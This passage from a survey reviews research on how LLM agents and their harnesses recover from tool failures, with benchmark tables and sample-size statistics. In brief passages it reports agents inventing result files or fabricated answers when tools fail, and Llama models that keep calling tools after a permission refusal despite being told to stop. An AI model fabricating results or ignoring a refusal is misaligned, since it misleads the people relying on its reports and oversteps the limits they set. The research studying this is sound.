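A harness can also help decide what to do after a tool fails. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compared several recovery rules on 100 tasks with the same schedule of faults. Their software classifies the failure, then retries a call that timed out, repairs a malformed argument or replaces stale data, and then checks the result. It completed 98.8% of the tasks, compared with 94.5% for software that only retries and 93.8% for software that makes a whole new plan.

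The gap grew when each method had only one recovery attempt. The classifying software completed 94.0% of tasks, replanning 88.2% and retrying 85.3%. This makes sense, because a wrong first response does much more harm when there is no second attempt.

These figures show how much a good diagnosis helps, but they probably overstate how well such software would work in real use. The main test used scripted tools and no live model, and only a small follow-up included one. The software also relies on a fixed list of failure types, and faults in live services won't always fit that list.

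### The same error in a different place

Woo and colleagues left the decision to the model but varied where the error message appeared in the conversation, whether a sentence of guidance came with it, and whether the failed call stayed visible to the model. For a transient error, the guidance said that the failure was temporary and that repeating the same call should work. The table gives the percentage of 60 cases in which a model repeated the call.

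| Model | Error in the tool result | Same, with guidance | Error and guidance in the user's message, failed call removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 8 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 23 | 100 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 | 55 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 98 | 100 |

Qwen3 8B almost never retried when the advice to retry came in the tool result, and always did when it came in the user's message. Testing the model with only one of these placements would lead to the wrong conclusion about its ability.

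But removing the failed call had a serious side effect on the Llama models. When a tool refused permission, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, but in only 2% with the call removed. Even when told not to call any tool again, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B never stopped in 60 attempts. It stopped in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed call.

Woo and colleagues therefore settled on a form that keeps the failed call and adds a new user turn containing the error and the guidance. With this form, Llama 3.3 70B stopped every time. Across 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, this form did slightly better on average than the one that removes the call. Nearly all of that advantage came from the Llama models, and Qwen2.5 7B did a little worse with it.

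They then built the new turn into an inference engine, the program that runs a model and turns each conversation into the text it reads. The engine has to recognise errors by itself. Five of the models attempted ToolMaze's linear tasks with this feature off and on:

| Condition | Three models, 7–8B | Two models, 32–70B |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 61.0 → 60.0 | 83.0 → 86.0 |
| Explicit transient | 2.7 → 28.3 | 45.0 → 55.0 |
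| Explicit permanent | 48.3 → 51.0 | 51.0 → 62.0 |

Success rose by 14.2 points for the small models and 10.5 for the large ones, averaged over the two kinds of fault. Almost all of the small models' gain came from retrying after transient faults. The large models also got better at stopping, which is the only way to pass a linear task with a permanent fault.

The engine gave correct guidance for 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and none for 66%, because it didn't recognise the wording. Guidance based on the exact fault injected did 17 to 19 points better still, even though it was placed in the tool result, usually the weaker position. So accurate information about the fault seems to matter at least as much as where the model reads it. Unlike ToolMaze's warning prompt, this guidance arrives when the call fails and applies to that error.

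On Kraishan's tasks, the new turn made no measurable difference (−1.1 points for the small models and +0.5 for the large ones), much like Kraishan's own added instruction to check each result. There was probably little to gain, because only the missing tool had clearly changed the final state in Kraishan's experiment, and the engine gives no guidance for that error. The software with exact information about the fault did no better than the engine on these tasks.

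A small test with a coding agent shows a different benefit. The agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it, but the service refused access. With the feature on, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs, after a single request each time. With it off, Qwen3 8B reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a file of invented results in 33%, while Qwen3 32B did each in 50%. The test had only six tasks. Because the guidance told the agent to report the problem, the result is evidence that a harness can prevent made-up results by giving good instructions.

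(The engine doesn't know whether a tool is safe to call twice, so its advice to retry could cause a double payment.)

Woo and colleagues also found larger differences unrelated to recovery. On ToolMaze tasks without faults, Llama 3.3 70B passed 82% in their engine and 24% in llama.cpp, a widely used alternative. On Kraishan's tasks, Llama 3.1 8B had at least 120 runs end in errors on each of three other engines. One couldn't read the model's tool calls, and the other two rejected conversations that contained several calls in one turn. A tester who didn't look at the records could easily blame the model. Woo wrote the engine that performed better, but it also had parsing bugs, and the researchers had to fix one during the study.

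### Training a model to recover

Researchers can test whether the model makes the difference by training the same model on examples of recovery. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) did this in *PALADIN*, using more than 50,000 example runs in which a tool fails and the agent responds well, with recoveries written by GPT-5. Their method also adds software that compares each error with about 55 known failures and gives the model the matching recovery instructions.

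They published results for the full method, for training without the look-up, and for CRITIC, a comparison method that uses prompting instead of training. Their version of CRITIC could consult recovery instructions 70% of the time. Together, the results form a rough crossed design, with training and software as the two factors. The table shows the percentage of failures each model recovered from.

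| Model | Neither | Training only | CRITIC with instructions | Training and look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 61.4 | 76.3 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7 | 73.3 | 81.7 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 81.2 | 89.9 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 48.6 | 63.4 | 79.8 |

Training raised recovery by 27 to 38 points in all four models, so recovery depends on the model as well as the software around it. But instructions given at the moment of failure helped every model more than training did. Chen and colleagues also found that instructions helped more than training with Qwen3 4B in Bench2Robust. In both studies, combining the two worked best.

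Training Gemma only on successful tool use raised its task completion from 23.6% to 57.4%, but it recovered from just 32.8% of failures. This supports Zhu and colleagues' suggestion, based on their scaling fit, that recovery may need its own training. It is better evidence than the fit because it comes from changing one model's training rather than comparing different models.

The absolute figures are less trustworthy. GPT-5 wrote the example recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the runs, following guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. So the models were shown roughly what the grader rewarded, both in training and in their instructions. Vuddanti and colleagues also tested faults outside the collection and report that recovery remained close to 80% or better, but GPT-5 simulated and graded those runs as well. All four models are small and now old.

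### Current models in five harnesses

The best evidence on how much the harness matters for current models comes from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), although it injects no faults. It ran 19 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety. The December edition covers 84,600 attempts, up from 53,100 by 12 models in November.

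The tools in these tasks work normally, so the results show how much the harness affects ordinary success but don't directly measure recovery. The tasks do require agents to deal with bad information. In one, a saved web page lists a restaurant as open, but an email says it has a private event that evening.

Among the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the best and worst models in the same harness were typically 47.9 points apart, while the best and worst harnesses for the same model were typically 8.3 points apart. These gaps exaggerate the contrast somewhat because there are more models than harnesses, and a larger group tends to have more extreme members. The standard deviation, which avoids most of this problem, is about 14.5 points across models and about 3.6 across harnesses.

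Among the five best models, the order reverses, with a gap of 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. That is partly inevitable, since Koc and colleagues picked these models for their similar high scores. It is still the comparison that matters to a buyer who is choosing among the leading models. Some of the pass rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
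|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 63.7 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 38.1 | 49.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 34.1 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 19.6 |
| Average of 18 models | 44.7 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 42.4 | 42.2 |

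No harness is much better than the others on average, but the averages hide differences between particular pairings of model and harness. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but loses to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. MiMo does worst in Codex, where Gemini does best.

ShellBench gives little support to the idea that models do best in their own maker's harness. Anthropic makes Claude Code and OpenAI makes Codex, but only two of the eight models from these companies did best in their maker's harness, about what chance would produce. A rival's harness may be a handicap, though, since all five OpenAI models had their lowest score in Claude Code. *Harness-Bench* (2026), another comparison of harnesses, however, cites an earlier study that found that proprietary models do best in their maker's harness.

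Some of these gaps may have a simple technical cause. Gemini failed every requirement in 13.7% of its attempts in Pi and 13.1% in Claude Code, but in at most 1.3% in each of the other three harnesses. Koc and colleagues treat failing every requirement as a sign that the agent delivered no result. If Gemini had passed these attempts as often as the rest, it would have scored about 63% in Pi and 62% in Claude Code, and most of its difference between harnesses would disappear. Muse Wonder Full failed every requirement in 18.9% of its attempts in Claude Code, its worst harness, and in under 0.5% elsewhere. The published data don't show whether the model, the harness or the connection between them caused these failures. In a test with injected faults, such failures would look like poor recovery unless the tester had also run the same model and harness without faults.

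## How far a ranking of model families can be trusted

With ToolMaze's standard prompt, GPT-5.5 ranked first in average success under faults, ahead of second-place DeepSeek V4 Pro by one run out of 1,600. Even a large gap can be misleading if the models were tested under different conditions.

### Conditions that have to match

A fair comparison gives every model the same tasks, faults, prompt, harness and step limit. A mismatch in any of these can make equally good models look different. For example, the four models in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* together answered correctly in 60.0% of runs with a timeout, but in only 6.6% of runs with a refused permission. If two models both had these success rates, but one got 60% timeouts and 40% refusals and the other got the reverse, they would score 39% and 28%.

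The choice of harness can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of robot tasks without injected faults, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the tests in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 26%. In Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra solved 22% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25%. Harnesses also differ in what they do when Google's content filter blocks a reply from Gemini 4 Argon. Antigravity CLI ends the session, which gives the model no chance to recover, while Codex sends the request again and Claude Code asks the model to continue.

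A low step limit penalises models that make more calls. Agents reached Kraishan's limit of 15 tool calls in 23.2% of clean runs but 31.7% of runs with a renamed parameter. Some of those runs might have finished with ToolMaze's limit of 25 steps.

Without repeated clean runs, a tester can mistake a consistent model for a robust one. In Kraishan's experiment, the ordinary version of Claude Haiku 4.5 ended faulted runs in the same state as its clean run 68.3% of the time, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek V3. That looks like a 26-point lead in recovery. But two clean runs agreed 84.4% of the time for Claude and 41.7% for DeepSeek, so faults cost Claude about 16 points and DeepSeek nothing. (This doesn't make DeepSeek the better model, because a model that inconsistent has little agreement to lose.)

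The models being compared must also encounter the fault at similar rates, and they often don't when it occurs only if the agent calls a particular tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, put a wrong argument into each agent's first tool call. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, so there was usually no call to corrupt. It tended to write a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness ended the run as soon as it saw an answer. This made the model look almost immune to the fault, with an error rate of 94.9% without it and 95.4% with it. In an earlier analysis, the model had appeared to reject 95% of the injected errors.

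A fault can also fail to fire, or fire without changing anything. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the fault never fired in 118 of 2,100 runs, and in another 84 it fired on a result that the software couldn't degrade, such as a single row of data. Even when a fault reaches every model, the models may not all get the same evidence against it, as He and colleagues found with the false update report.

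### How an error spreads, and how much of it judges see

Gurram's main experiment measured how much damage one wrong argument in a tool call does. The agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. After the model wrote its first call, the software changed one argument to another valid value, such as London to Manchester. In that case, the agent received Manchester's weather and could discover the problem only from the result.

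Gurram compared each faulted run with a clean run of the same task by the same model, giving 1,085 pairs from seven models. The wrong argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where the altered call ran without an error message, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Altogether, 286 correct answers became wrong. In 157 of those cases, the agent made the necessary calls but never repeated the altered one with the right argument.

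These figures come from software that recomputes what the tools should have returned, then checks the agent's calls and the values in its answer. Gurram also graded the same runs with a majority vote of three judge models and with a simple text match:

| Grader | Change in error rate from the wrong argument | DeepSeek V3, clean accuracy | Gemini 2.0 Flash, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software check | +22.0 points | 69.3% | 5.6% |
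| Three judge models | +2.5 points | 34.0% | 29.4% |
| Text match | −3.2 points | 71.2% | 63.4% |

The judges missed most of the damage and nearly all of the gap between the two models. They had to compare each answer with a reference text that only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they couldn't tell whether a temperature was right. People did no better with the same texts. Three annotators agreed closely, but in the 18 cases where their majority disagreed with the software, the recomputed results supported the software in 16 and the annotators in none, and the other two were ambiguous.

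The judges' agreement with the annotators also depended heavily on the prompt and the judge model. It ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges are much more consistent when they have the correct answer and a simple question. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two judges reached an agreement of 0.91 when they classified answers as correct, fabricated or honest failures, but only 0.58 when they had to name the type of behaviour.

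An April version of Gurram's study put the probability that an error spreads at about 0.62. Gurram has withdrawn that figure because the old scoring partly used a wrong final answer as evidence that the error had spread. The 22 points are a poor guide to current agents, because the models are old and the harness didn't show them which arguments each tool accepts. But the problem with judges applies to any test that gives them no correct answer to compare with.

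### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose one model recovers from 60% of faults and another from 65%. To detect that gap, a tester needs this many independent runs per model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recovery rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,470 runs per model. Detecting a difference between recovery rates of 60% and 70% takes only about 350 runs per model. ToolMaze has 400 tasks for each type of fault, enough to detect gaps of about ten points on one fault type but not gaps of five.

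Ranking many models makes false positives more likely. Nine models form 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally good, we would expect about two pairs to show a statistically significant difference by chance. Scores from single runs also vary a lot. Woo and colleagues cite variation of 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

The formula assumes independent runs, but most researchers repeat a few dozen tasks. If a task is easy, ten successes on it mostly show that this one task is easy. A standard correction is

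effective number of runs = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of runs, m is the number per task, and ρ measures how alike the results on one task are (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same). Kraishan's 374 runs with a silent fault came from 24 tasks, and agents noticed the fault in 58.8% of them. If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 54% to 64%. Kraishan allowed for the repeated tasks and got 45.7% to 71.2%, which is about as wide as 57 independent runs would give. That implies a ρ of about 0.38, and at that value, no number of repeats on the same 24 tasks would be worth more than about 63 independent runs. A tester who only wants to know how a model does on those 24 tasks doesn't have this problem, but a buyer usually has other tasks in mind.

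Gupta's AgentFaultBench shows that the strength of a result can depend heavily on which units are treated as independent. For GPT-4o mini, recovery advice did better than a neutral message in 2 matched pairs of runs, worse in 20 and the same in 194. If the nine tasks are treated as independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large 1.6% of the time. But the tasks are variations on three kinds of incident. If those three kinds are the units instead, the figure is 25%, the lowest this test can give with three units.

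Pairing results by task restores some of the lost precision, because a hard task is usually hard for both models. Only tasks where one model succeeds and the other fails help to separate them. Two models with recovery rates of 60% and 65% will disagree on 47% of tasks if their results are unrelated, and pairing then doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. If they disagree on 20%, about 625 tasks are enough, and if they disagree on 10%, about 310. Pairing requires researchers to publish the result for each task along with the averages.

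### The order across benchmarks

This table ranks models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek from best to worst. It also includes Doubao because that model came first in one of the tests. The last column compares the order of the makers with the order in the first row.

| Test | Score | Order | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, standard prompt | Success under faults, % | GPT-5.5 31.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro 31.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 21.9 | Reference |
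| Zhu and colleagues, warning prompt | Success under faults, % | Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.3, GPT-5.5 43.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 42.0, DeepSeek V4 Pro 40.8 | No |
| Tian and colleagues | Success under faults, % | Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite 51.3, GPT-5.4 45.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro 42.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash 41.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.0 | Yes, apart from Doubao |
| ToolRobustBench | Success with disturbed tool output, % | Claude Sonnet 4.6 56.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro 51.2, GPT-5.4 mini 50.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro 48.1 | No |
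| RITE | Success after a silent wrong value, % | Claude Opus 4.8 40, GPT-5.5 36 | No |
| ParaRecover | Repair score, % | DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.2, Claude Opus 4.6 55.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.2, GPT-5.2 41.2 | No |
| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | Correct answers under faults, % | DeepSeek V4 67.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 62.9 | Yes |
| Li's test with a slow first request | Runs with a duplicated action, % (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra 25, Gemini 3.8 Flash 59, Claude Opus 5.5 68 | Yes |
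| Princeton University | Share of clean success kept under faults | Most models close to the maximum | No clear order |

No company's model ranks first in every benchmark. OpenAI's model is first in ToolMaze with the standard prompt but last in ParaRecover, and Anthropic's is last in ToolMaze but first in ToolRobustBench. The match between the first row and the results of Tian and colleagues is weaker than it looks, because the DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude scores in that study are too close together to rank.

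Most rows compare different models, which could explain the changes in order. But DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both appear in the first four rows, so their order can be compared across them. DeepSeek leads by 9.2 points in ToolMaze with the standard prompt and by 1.5 in the study by Tian and colleagues. Claude leads by 1.2 in ToolMaze with the warning and by 5.6 in ToolRobustBench. A plausible explanation is that Claude's main weakness in ToolMaze was that it often didn't retry unless the prompt mentioned failures, and ToolRobustBench doesn't let models retry.

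Woo and colleagues give a more direct reason to expect such reversals. Their change to how errors reach the model helped in ToolMaze but not on Kraishan's tasks. A model that handles errors better without that change could likewise rise in one ranking but not the other.

The order also depends on which score a researcher reports. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, DeepSeek V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are less than five points apart in correct answers, but DeepSeek made up an answer in 5.5% of faulted runs and Claude in 19.0%. The difference in made-up answers matters more to an operator who can tolerate an agent admitting that it couldn't get the data. In the same study, the type of fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in made-up answers as the model did.

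*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first for task success, at 64%, and last for recovery after mistakes. Part of that contrast may be a selection effect, because a model that makes few mistakes may make them mostly on hard tasks, where recovering is also hard.

### Tests of the newest models

The main comparisons cover GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. No paper seems to have compared GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 under injected tool faults yet. ShellBench includes Fable 5.2 and a version of Gemini 4, but its tools work normally.

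There is more evidence on the models just before these. In AgentFaultBench, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84 of 96 runs on recoverable cases without advice and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 83, with one unknown outcome. GPT-4o mini completed 67. Both leading models reached the test's ceiling, so it can't rank them, and Gupta warns that their settings also differed. Harder faults might separate them. In a separate experiment, recovery advice made Sol fail 17 runs that it passed with a neutral message, all of them involving a burst of server errors.

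*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests recovery, but with robots and from an agent's own mistakes rather than from broken tools. Six models attempted 40 simulated tasks with hidden traps, each task in three versions. In one task, a key turns only counterclockwise, so an agent that turns it the usual way has to notice that the lock hasn't opened and work out why. The table gives the percentage of the 120 cases that each model solved.

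| Model | First attempt, no mistakes | First attempt, after repairing a mistake | First attempt, total | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.0 | 32.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.0 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 20.0 |

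Astra's lead over Opus on the first attempt is three cases out of 120, far too few to show which is better. The harness could also have affected the result, since Astra ran in Codex and Opus in Claude Code. Changing the harness moved Sonnet 5.5's score by only 2.5 points in these tasks, but in *Embodied First Exam*, Astra scored 12 points lower in Claude Code.

Both leading models had more trouble finding the cause of a failure than fixing it. When Xie and colleagues told fresh agents the hidden cause after a failed attempt, recovery rose from 43% to 93% for Opus and from 29% to 71% for Astra. Tian and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told older models what was wrong with their tools.

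### Differences within one maker's range

LEAF results differ much more among one company's models than between the best models of the two leading companies. On the first attempt, OpenAI's best and worst models are 42.5 points apart and Anthropic's two are 20.8 points apart, while the two companies' best models are 2.5 points apart. The gaps within each company are partly due to ordinary skill. For example, Sonnet kept hold of an object on its first grasp in 30% of cases, compared with 68% for Opus.

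When tools fail, too, models from the same family can differ more than models from different makers. In Lia and Dipta's test of duplicated actions, the gap within each family was at least 16 points, while the two better models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were one point apart. In the study by Tian and colleagues, models from four makers (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash) scored within 1.5 points of each other. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3.5 35B's score by 4.7 points, and GPT-5.4 scored 9.4 points higher than GPT-4o.

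A ranking of families depends heavily on which model represents each maker. ToolMaze, for example, compares Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the middle of Anthropic's range, with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Release dates matter just as much. In LEAF, GPT-5.6 Sol ties for last place on the first attempt and GPT-6.1 Sol ties for second, so judging OpenAI by the older model would underestimate the newer one by 40 points.
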